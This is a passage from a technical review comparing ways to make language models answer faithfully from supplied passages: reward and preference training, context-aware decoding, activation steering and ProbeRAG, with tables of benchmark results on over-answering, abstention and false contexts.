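| Answerable single-hop, unanswerable multi-hop | 3.3% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 83.2% | 1.1% | 14.7% |
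| Paired contexts | 18.1% | 10.6% | 61.0% | 13.7% | 7.7% | 75.3% |

When the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different datasets, the model learned to recognise the dataset instead of checking the passage. An ordinary test could easily miss this. If a trainer tested the model in the second row only on the kinds of questions in its training data, it would score 82% on answerable multi-hop questions and 99% on unanswerable single-hop ones. A developer could make the same mistake by adding refusals from another source to an existing set of questions.

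The shortcut also affected results on ConFiQA, which was not in the training data. ConFiQA's short passages resemble SQuAD's, and the model that had seen only answerable single-hop questions over-answered 83% of the time on ConFiQA.

Qwen3-4B was much less vulnerable. Its strict accuracy on multi-hop questions was 32.9% before training, 45.5% and 47.3% after training on the two mismatched versions, and 60.5% after training on the paired one. Unlike the other versions, the paired version gives each question both contexts and draws both kinds of example from each source. The second difference might be enough by itself, and it would take less work because nobody would have to write two contexts for every question.

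### The balance between answering and declining

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of answerable examples. The table averages Llama-3.1-8B's results over the four parts of the benchmark.

| Answerable share of training data | Strict accuracy | Over-answering | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 74.4% |
| 25% | 52.8% | 16.3% | 15.7% |
| 50% | 62.2% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| 75% | 48.8% | 37.4% | 5.8% |
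| 100% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.0% |

The even mix did best, but the experiment tried only five shares, so the true optimum could lie anywhere near it. The threshold above helps explain this pattern. When a model can't tell whether a context is sufficient, its best estimate of s is the share of answerable examples in training. A share of 75% is above the threshold for any value of p, so the model does better to answer, while at 25% it does better to decline.

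The balance of the data also affected how much the choice of reward mattered. A second reward gave −1 for a wrong answer to an answerable question, the same as for declining. When half the examples were answerable, this made little difference. Llama-3.1-8B's strict accuracy on ConFiQA's true passages was 77.0% with the first reward and 75.9% with the second. When only a quarter were answerable, it was 67.0% with the first reward and 1.4% with the second. The smaller Llama model's accuracy also collapsed, but Qwen3-4B's fell by only five points.

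The way GRPO works probably explains this, since it learns from differences in reward between replies to the same question. Under the second reward, once a model has almost stopped giving right answers, all its replies to an answerable question earn −1, so it has nothing to learn from. Under the first reward, a wrong answer still earns more than a refusal, so the model keeps attempting answers. With balanced data, the reward apparently doesn't need to be designed as carefully.

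### Size, quality or composition

Nobody hand-checked the insufficient contexts in the training pool of 3,997 questions. The students who checked the test questions had rejected 24% of the SQuAD rewrites. If the training rewrites were equally flawed, about a quarter of the 1,997 single-hop pairs rewarded the model for declining when it should have answered. Even without hand-checked contexts, paired training nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's strict accuracy on single-hop questions. Cleaner labels might have raised it further.

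Few experiments vary only the size of the training set. *SCOPE* (2025) reports results for summarising models after SFT on half of a dataset and on all of it. With the full dataset, a checker's score for Llama-2-7B rose from 56.2 to 56.4 on XSum and from 80.5 to 82.6 on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations. For Mistral-7B, the score stayed at 57.3 on XSum and rose from 81.9 to 82.5 on SAMSum. These are older models trained without rewards or rejected answers, and more XSum data might not be expected to help because its example summaries contain so many unsupported details. For training on contrasts between good and bad answers, the closest evidence is still Fu's experiment, in which 1,000 items worked better than 12,000.

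Doubling the data changed the scores by about two points at most, while changing the sources or the balance moved strict accuracy by as much as 60 points. The measures and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the composition of the data seems to matter much more than its size once there are a few thousand examples. The effect of data quality is harder to judge because none of these experiments compared checked and unchecked versions of the same data.

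Training examples unrelated to answering from passages can also affect faithfulness. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models after general-purpose DPO. Tulu-3 8B, an open model, faithfully summarised 96.2% of the sources that agreed with the outlook its alignment training had given it, but only 70.1% of those that opposed it. The gap was slightly larger for the 70-billion-parameter version. Leaving the safety examples out of training made the summaries more faithful overall, but it also substantially weakened the models' alignment.

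### From true passages to false ones

Training a model to rely on true passages may also make it rely more on false ones. The paired training used only true passages, from SQuAD and two multi-hop datasets. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer to 47.0% of the ConFiQA questions with false passages, up from 29.6%. With true passages, its accuracy on the same questions rose from 84.5% to 85.8%. The training therefore increased the model's reliance on false passages, but it still gave their answers far less often than those of true passages. The trained model also declined to answer 19% of the questions with false passages, compared with 9% of those with true ones, which suggests that it still detected some of the false information.

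This transfer is welcome when the developer chose the documents, but harmful when a search returns a page with an error or someone plants a false passage. Even models without faithfulness training are easy to mislead this way. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models that answered from misleading passages repeated the planted name 59.6% of the time and gave the true answer only 4.3% of the time. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) inserted common misconceptions into the context as a worst case, and a standard RAG setup was then right only 15.0% of the time.

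Context-DPO and CANOE both train on false passages, so they would probably lower such scores further. Bi and colleagues' test on swapped search questions provides some evidence for this, since training made Llama-3-8B far less likely to mention the real answer. Neither method trains the model to distinguish a passage that an experimenter falsified from a web page that is wrong.

### Training models to resist bad contexts

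Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, tried to train the opposite habit. Their benchmark, MIST, has 1,000 questions, each in four versions: with no hint, a hint towards a wrong answer, a hint towards the right answer, or irrelevant text. The hints look like forum replies, answer keys or sentences from retrieved documents.

The DPO training data came from questions that a model answered correctly without a hint but incorrectly after a misleading one. The correct reply was the preferred answer, and the misled reply was the rejected one. One training set used these pairs only with misleading hints, while the other repeated each pair under all four conditions. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B.

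| Training | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| DPO, misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| SFT, all four conditions | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 68.7% |
| DPO, all four conditions | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

A model that ignored every hint would score about 71% in the third column of results. The model trained only on misleading hints scored 56.4%, so it had apparently learned to reject hints. Training on all four conditions made the model almost as resistant to misleading hints without this damage. The harm from unbalanced data was much smaller for Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy with correct hints fell from 98.1% to 95.4%. Sun and colleagues used only one training seed, so small differences in the table mean little.

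One weakness of their balanced data is that the preferred reply is the same in all four conditions, so a model could satisfy every pair by ignoring the hints. The Llama model didn't do this, since a correct hint still raised its accuracy by eight points, compared with nine before training.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model when to answer from memory. Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), rewards the correct answer whether or not the retrieved passage supports it. For each question, the model writes 16 answers with the passage and 16 without it. Training then compares all 32 answers together and treats those written without the passage as if the model had written them with it.

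Suppose a passage falsely puts Kyiv in South America. The model writes four answers using the passage, which repeat the error, and four from memory, which say Europe. Plain GRPO would use only the first four, and because they all get a reward of 0, the model would learn nothing from them. The method pools all eight, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the answers from memory get an advantage of 1 while the others get −1. When the passage is right and the memory is wrong, the method shrinks the penalty on the answers from memory to as little as a hundredth of its full size, which keeps the model from abandoning its memory altogether.

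The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave the true answer. The first two result columns are averages over the three parts of ConFiQA, and the last is an average over three multi-hop datasets that mix useful passages with distractors.

| Method | True passages | False passages | True and false together | Irrelevant passages | Partly relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 28.0% | 28.0% | 29.7% | 64.5% | 16.9% |
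| Passage, no training | 68.8% | 10.9% | 59.5% | 62.2% | 16.4% |
| SFT | 74.8% | 22.6% | 68.5% | 66.6% | 24.7% |
| GRPO | 78.3% | 24.2% | 75.3% | 66.5% | 24.6% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% | 76.3% | 67.6% | 27.0% |

The method scored almost 13 points higher than plain GRPO on false passages and about one point lower on true ones. Doubling the weight given to answers written with the passage lowered accuracy from 37.3% to 32.7% on chains in which every fact is false, but raised it from 75.5% to 78.0% with the corresponding true passages. The advantage also depends on the model. When true and false passages appeared together, Llama-3.1-8B did better with plain GRPO (76.6%) than with the method (73.7%).

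These results provide less evidence about transfer than the range of conditions suggests, because the researchers trained separate models on the same kinds of questions and passages they tested them on, except for two of the multi-hop datasets. On those two, Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO by 3.6 and 0.3 points.

One result also suggests that the model may have learned something specific to ConFiQA. On chains with one false fact, it was right 43.9% of the time with the false passage but only 36.7% with no passage. The true facts in the rest of the chain may have helped. The model may also have learned to spot swapped names, which would help little with ordinary mistakes on web pages.

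The share of false passages in training mattered more than the method. The table gives accuracy on the same chains.

| False passages in training | GRPO, false passages | Knowledgeable-R1, false passages | GRPO, true passages | Knowledgeable-R1, true passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9% | 43.9% | 77.6% | 75.1% |
| 25% | 20.0% | 29.3% | 74.9% | 73.8% |
| 1% | 14.3% | 17.3% | 73.6% | 72.1% |

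The paper takes the small gain at 1% as proof that the model learned a rule for judging passages, not just how often they are false. But plain GRPO with an even mix resisted false passages better than the special method did with 1%. A developer who trains on ordinary retrieved pages, few of which contain planted errors, should expect results closer to those in the bottom row.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that SFT did not make models more robust to distractors and that rewarding correct answers helped only a little. Adding a reward for the model's written rationale worked better in every distractor setting. The paper attributes this to the fact that a reward for the answer alone treats a lucky answer from memory the same as one drawn from the right passage. The same argument is made for scoring steps.

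### Why a fixed preference fails somewhere

A trained model carries the same preference into every setting, and *Don't Pick a Winner* shows mathematically why this is costly. It gives a correct answer 1 point, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0. Let π be the share of contexts whose answer is right. A method that doesn't take π into account has the expected score

$$S(\pi) = \pi\, S_{\text{right}} + (1-\pi)\, S_{\text{wrong}}$$

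which is a straight line. Suppose a faithful model scores 0.7 with right contexts and −0.6 with wrong ones, while a model that answers from memory is right as often as wrong and always scores 0. The faithful model is the better choice when π is above 46%, and the other is better below that. Someone who knew π could choose the better method each time and would never do worse than either line. The argument assumes that right and wrong contexts look the same in every setting and that only their proportions change.

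To test this, the researchers took questions about Wikidata facts and changed only the facts in the context. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the context or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 points out of 100 with correct facts and between −57 and −74 with wrong ones. Methods that relied on memory avoided the losses from wrong facts but gained much less from correct ones. On questions that the model could answer from memory, it was right only 8.2% of the time after reading wrong facts, although the prompt let it use its own knowledge. TCR, which trains how a model weighs the two sources, did not solve the problem either. It scored 17.0 overall with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 27.5 for a plain prompt. The researchers did not test Knowledgeable-R1.

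The paper's alternative leaves the language model unchanged. The model first lists what it knows, and a small trained classifier then estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is right. The user supplies π, and the system adjusts the candidates that come from the context:

$$\operatorname{logit} P' = \operatorname{logit} P + \operatorname{logit} \pi - \operatorname{logit} \pi_0, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

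Here π₀ is the share of correct contexts in the classifier's training data, which was 25%. If the classifier gives an answer from the context a 20% chance of being correct and the user says that 90% of contexts are correct, the chance becomes 87%.

With π set correctly, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, against 29.4 and 27.5 for the best other methods. It did badly on subjects where the model's answers from memory were mostly wrong. On housing law, one such subject for Qwen, it scored 2.0, while a plain prompt scored 11.4. The system's probabilities also transferred poorly to outside tests. On one such test with Llama, it gave its answers an average 49% chance of being right, but only 18% were.

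All these scores measure whether answers are factually correct, so they don't show that faithfulness training fails to make models follow the context. For a hospital that checks its documents, π is close to 1, and following the context is close to the best policy. The danger is that someone will connect a model trained for such documents to an open web search.

### Effects on general abilities

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training damaged abilities unrelated to using supplied passages. The table gives scores before and after the paired training.

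| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 33.4 → 38.0 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 79.8 → 81.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 36.1 → 36.6 | 29.7 → 29.1 | 34.9 → 31.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 29.3 → 30.3 | 31.8 → 25.3 | 44.4 → 41.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 76.9 → 77.8 | 73.0 → 74.8 | 82.8 → 83.6 |

Most of the scores support the paper's conclusion that faithfulness training leaves general abilities intact. The smaller Llama model's drop on GPQA-Diamond could be chance, because that test has only 198 questions. Qwen3-4B's drop on MMLU-Pro is less likely to be chance, because that test has about 12,000 questions.

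Training on refusals may lower MMLU-Pro scores, because a model that has learned to decline may occasionally do so on an exam question that comes without a passage. In the experiment that varied the share of answerable examples, all three models scored lowest on MMLU-Pro after training only on unanswerable questions and highest after training only on answerable ones. Qwen3-4B scored 30.9 and 35.7, respectively.

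If so, the effect is small. After training only on unanswerable questions, Llama-3.1-8B declined about three quarters of the answerable benchmark questions, but its MATH500 score fell only from 33.4 to 31.8. Its refusals were evidently tied to prompts that supply a context. But none of these tests covers open-ended writing, where the graded VeriScore reward caused harm.

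## Direct comparisons with prompting, decoding and steering

A developer can also make a model follow its context without retraining it, by changing the prompt, the rule that picks each word, or the numbers passed between the model's layers. These changes are easy to undo, so if they made answers as faithful as training does, there would be little reason to collect preference pairs or design a reward.

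### Prompts

Bi and colleagues tested an opinion prompt, which asks for the answer in Bob's opinion. This turns a question about the world into a question about a speaker. The model may still have information about Dina Boluarte from training, but it has none about Bob, so the article is its only source for the answer.

*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer procedure, also without training. The model first writes down what it remembers about the question and breaks this into separate facts. A program then finds the parts of the context most similar to those facts. The model answers from these parts, checks whether they were enough, adds more of the context if they weren't, and reasons to a final answer. In the Peru example, the remembered fact that Boluarte is president would probably lead the program to the sentence about the new president, so even an outdated memory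 can help locate the conflict.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues also examined the errors that remain with simpler methods, counting answers that stuck to the model's memory and answers that took the wrong information from the context. On a version of SQuAD with altered facts, special prompts cut the first kind of error from 16.4% to 9% but raised the second from 7.1% to 14.1%, so the total hardly changed. Modified decoding raised the total slightly, from 23.5% to 25.4%. A method can therefore make a model rely more on the context without making it use the context more accurately.

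### Context-aware decoding

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Context-aware decoding (CAD) computes these probabilities twice, once with the context and once without, and boosts the tokens that the context made more probable. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, write the rule as

$$q(y) \propto p_{\text{ctx}}(y)\left[\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{p_{\text{mem}}(y)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

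where p_ctx is the probability with the context, p_mem is the probability without it, and α sets the strength. At α = 0, this is ordinary decoding.

Suppose the only candidates for the first word of the Peru answer are "Keiko" and "Dina". The article raises the probability of "Keiko" from 10% to 40%, but "Dina" is still more likely. With α = 1, "Keiko" scores 0.4 × (0.4/0.1) = 1.6 and "Dina" scores 0.6 × (0.6/0.9) = 0.4.

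| Next word | Without the article | With the article | CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keiko | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Dina | 90% | 60% | 20% |

To find the strength at which the choice flips, it helps to use the logarithm of the odds of "Keiko" against "Dina". This is −2.20 without the article and −0.41 with it. Jiang and colleagues show that CAD and several related methods all move along the line through these two values:

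$$\ell(\tau) = (1-\tau)\,\ell_{\text{mem}} + \tau\,\ell_{\text{ctx}}, \qquad \tau = 1+\alpha \text{ for CAD}$$

The line crosses zero at τ = 1.23, so any α above 0.23 makes the model choose "Keiko". A τ between 0 and 1 would instead blend the model's memory with the context.

CAD boosts whatever the context made more probable, including words that have nothing to do with the conflict. Suppose the model has written "Keiko Fujimori" and can either stop or continue. It would stop 90% of the time without the article and 70% of the time with it, because the article contains more that it could add. CAD with α = 1 lowers the chance of stopping to 38%, so the model usually keeps copying from the article.

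Jiang and colleagues observed this in the base version of Llama-3-8B, which had no instruction training. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it answered "Sudan" at a mild setting but copied a whole sentence from the context at a strong one. Qwen2.5-7B did the opposite, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". With correct passages from Natural Questions, CAD lowered Llama-3-8B's exact-match rate from 31.6% to 14.8%. Part of that drop must come from longer answers, since a correct name followed by extra words isn't an exact match.

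### Adaptive decoding

The adaptive variants try to intervene only where the two sets of probabilities conflict. AdaCAD replaces the fixed α with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. COIECD tests individual tokens for conflict and treats conflicting tokens differently from the rest. CoCoA combines three signals of conflict and confidence.

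AdaCAD can adjust the probabilities too little to change the answer. In the example above, the divergence is only 0.09, so AdaCAD raises the probability of "Keiko" from 40% to 44% and the model still writes "Dina".

Jiang and colleagues propose a decoding method that can also shift the model's output towards its memory. It compares the probability of the model's most likely next word with and without the context. If the context makes the model more confident, the method moves past the with-context probabilities, as AdaCAD does. Otherwise it moves back towards memory. They test it on questions where the context is wrong but the model's memory is right. Llama-3-8B answered 33.3% of these questions correctly with the new method, 4.5% with ordinary decoding and 0.8% with CAD.

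The method is more accurate here because it is less faithful to the context. In the Peru example, the model's confidence is 90% for "Dina" without the article and only 60% with it, so the method would favor the answer from memory and lower "Keiko" to 36%. High confidence doesn't show whether a remembered fact is still true.

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* describes a simpler approach that adds a bonus to the score of every token that appears in the source text. The bonus can be fixed, grow with the divergence, or favour the tokens that the model is attending to. The method did well on summaries, where one version with Llama-3-8B scored 66.9 for factual consistency on XSum, compared with 45.8 for CAD. It did badly on direct conflicts, where Mistral-7B gave the passage's answer about 36% of the time, compared with 50% with CAD and 74% with AdaCAD. Rewarding any word from the source also makes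 copying more likely, which would probably raise the method's factual-consistency scores.

### Steering

Inside the model, each layer turns a token into a long list of numbers called its activations. Steering adds a fixed list, the steering vector, to the activations at one layer while the model is answering. The usual recipe averages the activations for examples of wanted behaviour, subtracts the average for unwanted behaviour, and adds a multiple of the difference:

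$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{wanted}} - \bar{h}_{\text{unwanted}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha w$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) when the model gives the article's answer and (1, 2) when it gives its own. The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (2, −1). With α = 0.5, it moves a new activation from (1.5, 1.5) to (2.5, 1), close to the average for following the article.

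Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, built such vectors from 256 training examples of questions with altered passages. The wanted examples ended with the passage's answer and the unwanted ones with the original answer. They tested four models with five ways of finding or applying a vector. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Correct answer | Before steering | After steering, five methods |
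|---|---|---|---|
| Altered passage | The passage's answer | 35% | 52–57% |
| No passage | The original answer | 49% | 43–52% |
| Distracting passage | The original answer | 46% | 21–25% |

Four of the five methods roughly preserved the model's general knowledge, but the fifth lowered its score on a broad academic test from 55% to 28%. All five cut the model's accuracy by about half when the passage was a distraction, such as one naming the 1996 college basketball champion for a question about the 1994 champion. Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering makes models more likely to absorb irrelevant information.

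The distracting passages don't contain the answer, though, so a faithful model should decline, and the test would count a refusal as an error. The figures don't separate refusals from answers that repeat the wrong team. The model more likely repeated the wrong team, because none of the examples used to build the vectors taught it to decline. If so, steering made the model take an answer from the passage whether or not the passage contains one, much as training does when every training passage has an answer.

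Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compare a model's average activations for questions alone with those for the same questions after a false passage. They choose the layer where the two averages differ most in direction and change only the activation at the last token of the prompt. Adding the steering vector makes the model rely on its memory, and subtracting it makes the model rely on the passage.

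On NQ-Swap, a set of search questions with altered passages, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards memory raised the share of answers from memory from 33.7% to 56.8%, while steering it towards the passage raised the passage's share only from 49.4% to 55.5%. The same vector also raised the model's scores on two tests that weren't used to build it. On RGB, where the retrieved documents contain deliberate falsehoods, the score rose from 62 to 82. On CRAG, whose retrieved pages can be long, outdated or only partly relevant, it rose from 23.7 to 25.8. The large gain on planted falsehoods and the small one on ordinary pages suggest that a preference for memory isn't the main obstacle in ordinary retrieval.

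When there was no conflicting passage, steering towards the context also lowered the model's accuracy to between 86% and 92% on questions it had previously answered perfectly.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise*, adjust the outputs of attention heads (the parts of the model that move information between tokens) without using a fixed vector. Their method splits each head's output into a piece parallel to the layer's input and a piece perpendicular to it, then shrinks the perpendicular piece when it is unusually large compared with the other heads'. On NQ-Swap, this raised Llama-3-8B's score only from 60.6% to 63.0%, while CAD reached 74.2%. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the method slightly lowered the score, while CAD raised it from 76.1% to 84.7%. The fixed steering vector in the same comparison did worst with the smaller model, at 51.1%, but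 it came from a method for eliciting truthful answers rather than for following an altered passage.

### ProbeRAG's comparison

The broadest comparison of trained and lighter methods comes from *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, the source of the claim about rewards and preference data. It introduces ProbeRAG and compares it with nine other methods. The table gives F1 scores for two of the paper's models. The first two tests come from ConFiQA and swap either one fact or every fact in a chain. The third is the version of SQuAD with altered facts.

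| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: one fact | Llama-3.1-8B: whole chain | Llama-3.1-8B: SQuAD | Qwen3-8B: one fact | Qwen3-8B: whole chain | Qwen3-8B: SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | 58.5 | 28.0 | 64.5 | 72.5 | 59.6 | 63.8 |
| Opinion prompt | 76.9 | 67.4 | 66.0 | 78.8 | 70.7 | 63.8 |
| KRE, another prompt | 84.0 | 68.2 | 59.8 | 80.4 | 67.5 | 48.6 |
| FaithfulRAG | 70.4 | 70.3 | 61.3 | 75.3 | 72.3 | 66.2 |
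| CAD | 48.3 | 16.0 | 60.3 | 71.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 |
| COIECD | 67.1 | 28.5 | 67.0 | 78.5 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| AdaCAD | 55.7 | 43.3 | 66.4 | 76.9 | 64.2 | 72.6 |
| Context-DPO | 83.7 | 76.9 | 64.4 | 72.3 | 59.6 | 63.8 |
| CANOE | 82.3 | 80.9 | 65.4 | 92.2 | 85.2 | 69.4 |
| ParamMute | 78.3 | 70.6 | 64.2 | 90.5 | 86.3 | 69.2 |
| ProbeRAG | 93.1 | 89.2 | 68.4 | 95.7 | 90.7 | 71.5 |

ParamMute suppresses parts of the network that are important for recalling facts, and the paper counts it among the trained methods.

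On ConFiQA, the best trained methods usually did better than the lighter ones, but some prompts came close. With Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion prompt achieved about three quarters of CANOE's gain on whole chains. On single facts, the KRE prompt matched Context-DPO and slightly beat CANOE. But on FaithEval, a test with conflicts in the reasoning, the opinion prompt reduced Llama-3.1-8B's exact matches from 53.1% to 15.1%.

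All the trained methods used 13,500 ConFiQA items for training, and the ConFiQA test used the remaining ones. Their training therefore covered the same kind of passage and answer as the test, an advantage the prompts and decoding rules lacked. SQuAD is a better test of whether the training transfers, and there the advantage of training mostly disappeared. With Llama-3.1-8B, Context-DPO scored the same as plain context, and CANOE scored slightly below the opinion prompt. With Qwen3-8B, AdaCAD beat every trained method, including ProbeRAG. CANOE still gained 5.6 points over plain context, so its training transferred to some extent.

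Context-DPO's training run on Qwen3-8B probably failed. None of the model's scores on SQuAD, FaithEval or any part of ConFiQA changed by more than 0.3 points, whereas in Bi and colleagues' own experiment the same method tripled an earlier Qwen model's score on single facts. The ProbeRAG researchers ran all the baselines themselves and trained Context-DPO with the small set of added weights that they used for their own method, while CANOE updated every weight. The gap between Context-DPO and CANOE is therefore weak evidence about whether training on preference pairs works better or worse than training with rewards.

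### How ProbeRAG works

ProbeRAG first uses GPT-4o to split the context into single-fact sentences, then keeps the ten most similar to the question. The answering model processes each sentence, and a small network called a probe uses the resulting activations to predict whether the sentence conflicts with the model's memory. For Peru, the probe should flag the sentence saying that Fujimori took office. ProbeRAG puts markers around the flagged sentences and gives them to the model with the question.

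Fine-tuning teaches the model to pay attention to these sentences. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = \mathrm{mean}(1-a_{ij})$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the right answer. In the second, a_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j in a flagged sentence. If the average attention is 0.2, the second term is 0.8, and with λ = 0.1 it adds 0.08 to the loss. Accuracy was generally best with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. At higher values, the model put too much attention on the flagged sentences and too little on the question.

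With only 1,000 training examples, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified about 88% of ConFiQA cases and 82% of SQuAD cases. A random probe gave no benefit. In a separate test, markers alone raised an untrained model's F1 from 45.2 to 62.5.

ProbeRAG still depends on fine-tuning, and it uses the same 13,500 items as the methods it criticizes for needing a lot of data. When the researchers removed the attention term, leaving plain SFT on the selected and marked sentences, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.8 on whole chains. This was higher than both Context-DPO and CANOE in the same comparison, and it required no rejected answers or reward. The result also makes it seem even more likely that Bi and colleagues found almost no effect from SFT because of their settings.

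But the SFT version did worse than the untrained model outside ConFiQA. Its F1 fell from 64.5 to 58.2 on SQuAD and from 66.9 to 61.5 on FaithEval, while the full method raised these scores to 68.4 and 74.4. For Qwen3-8B, plain SFT improved both scores. A large set of examples was therefore enough to learn one kind of conflict, and the full method helped mainly with unfamiliar kinds, at least for Llama.

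### One method, opposite results

Comparisons of this kind depend on how well the researchers set up their rivals. CAD is the clearest case.

| Study | Model | Test | Ordinary decoding | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* | Llama-3.1-8B | SQuAD with altered facts, F1 | 64.5 | 60.3 |
| Zhang, Xiang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | SQuAD with altered facts, accuracy | 69.5 | 71.2 |
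| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, instruction-trained | NQ-Swap, exact match | 60.6 | 74.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, base | Natural Questions, exact match | 31.6 | 14.8 |

The two SQuAD results come from overlapping groups of researchers using the same model, yet CAD helped in one and hurt in the other. The measures differ, and F1 penalizes extra words. ProbeRAG set α to 0.9 and allowed answers of up to 128 tokens, so a run-on answer could lose most of its score even if it began with the right name. CAD's score of 16.0 on whole chains may therefore partly reflect long answers rather than the model reverting to memory. The NQ-Swap result is better evidence of whether CAD makes a model faithful, because it tests direct conflicts with an instruction-trained model.

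FaithfulRAG's results also depend on who runs the test. In its own paper, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on SQuAD from 69.5% to 86.3%. In ProbeRAG's comparison, it lowered F1 from 64.5 to 61.3, although exact matches rose by about four points.

Some of these comparisons are fairer than others. Goyal and Daumé's before-and-after results are a fair test of steering's side effects, since only the steering changes, but they don't include a trained model for comparison. Lou and colleagues chose the steering strength on separate validation questions and included a control with a meaningless vector, which didn't help. Zhao and colleagues adjusted their own method's settings for each type of task, which may have inflated its results. The fairest evidence on training against lighter methods is ProbeRAG's results for CANOE on SQuAD and FaithEval, because CANOE's training data came from other sources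 and the training clearly worked. With both Llama and Qwen, CANOE beat simply providing the context on both benchmarks, though a decoding method sometimes beat it on SQuAD.

None of these comparisons gives a model credit for declining to answer when the context is insufficient. A prompt can include an instruction to refuse, but CAD and steering towards the context only strengthen the context's influence. Preference pairs and rewards that train models to refuse therefore have an advantage that these comparisons don't measure.

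### A small trained helper

*SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) also combines training with decoding, using a small model trained with DPO to correct a larger one. It builds on speculative decoding, a standard way to speed up a model, in which a small model proposes the next tokens. The large model checks several at once and keeps those that fit its own probabilities.

Ordinary speculative decoding can't make the large model more faithful, because the large model rejects proposals it finds improbable. In a test with edited facts, it left the average probability of the words supported by the context at about 19%. SFAD lets the helper override the large model when the two disagree strongly and the helper is confident. It then adjusts the large model's scores, called logits:

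$$z^* = z_{\text{large}} + \lambda \max(z_{\text{small}} - z_{\text{large}},\, 0)$$

Suppose the large model gives "Keiko" a logit of 1 and "Dina" a logit of 2, which makes "Keiko" 27% probable. The helper gives them logits of 4 and 0. With λ = 0.9, the logit for "Keiko" rises to 3.7 and the logit for "Dina" stays at 2, which makes "Keiko" 85% probable. In the test with edited facts, SFAD raised the average probability of the supported words to 62%.

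The helper was Qwen3-1.7B, trained on about 36,000 pairs, and the large model was Qwen3-14B. Half of the pairs came from ConFiQA. For the rest, software changed names, numbers or relations in an answer to create the rejected version. On CLAPNQ's long answers, the support score rose from 59.7 to 90.9, while AdaCAD reached only 62.4. SFAD also took about a fifth less time per answer than the large model alone. (The paper elsewhere reports a speedup of 2.48 times, which would mean 60% less time.)

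Chen, Wang and Hu also trained the helper with SFT and found that it relied on memory much more than it did after DPO. Their new pairs worked better than ConFiQA's, but the 200 test cases came from one of the collections used to build the new pairs, which gave those pairs an advantage. The main tests don't include the large model trained on the same pairs or the trained helper answering alone, both of which would have been useful comparisons. The tests show that 36,000 pairs and a small training run can improve a larger model, but not that this is better than training the larger model directly.

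### What each method costs

The table compares the methods as these studies used them. The weak points are the ones that appeared in the tests.

| Method | Examples needed | Training | Time per answer | Access needed | How to undo it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion prompt | None | None | Almost unchanged | Text only | Change the prompt | Failed on FaithEval in one study |
| FaithfulRAG | None | None | Several model calls | Text only | Stop using it | Gains varied between studies |
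| CAD and variants | None, apart from tuning | None | 2 to 2.5 times as long | Token probabilities | Set α to 0 | Wrong contexts and answer length |
| Steering | 256 in Goyal and Daumé's study | Very little | Almost unchanged | Activations | Set α to 0 | Distracting passages |
| Context-DPO | 13,500 in ProbeRAG's comparison | A small set of added weights | Unchanged | Weights | Remove the added weights | One run had no effect |
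| CANOE | 13,500 in ProbeRAG's comparison | All weights, on four A100 chips | Longer if the model writes out its reasoning | Weights | Restore the old model | Wrong contexts |
| ProbeRAG | 13,500, plus 1,000 for the probe | Added weights and a probe | Several extra passes | Weights and activations | Remove the added parts | Depends on how well GPT-4o splits the context |
| SFAD | About 36,000 pairs | A 1.7-billion-parameter helper | About 0.8 times as long | Token probabilities of both models | Remove the helper | Its threshold may need retuning for new subjects |

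Steering took little compute. Goyal and Daumé allowed 15 hours on one old consumer graphics card for each combination of model and method, including evaluation.

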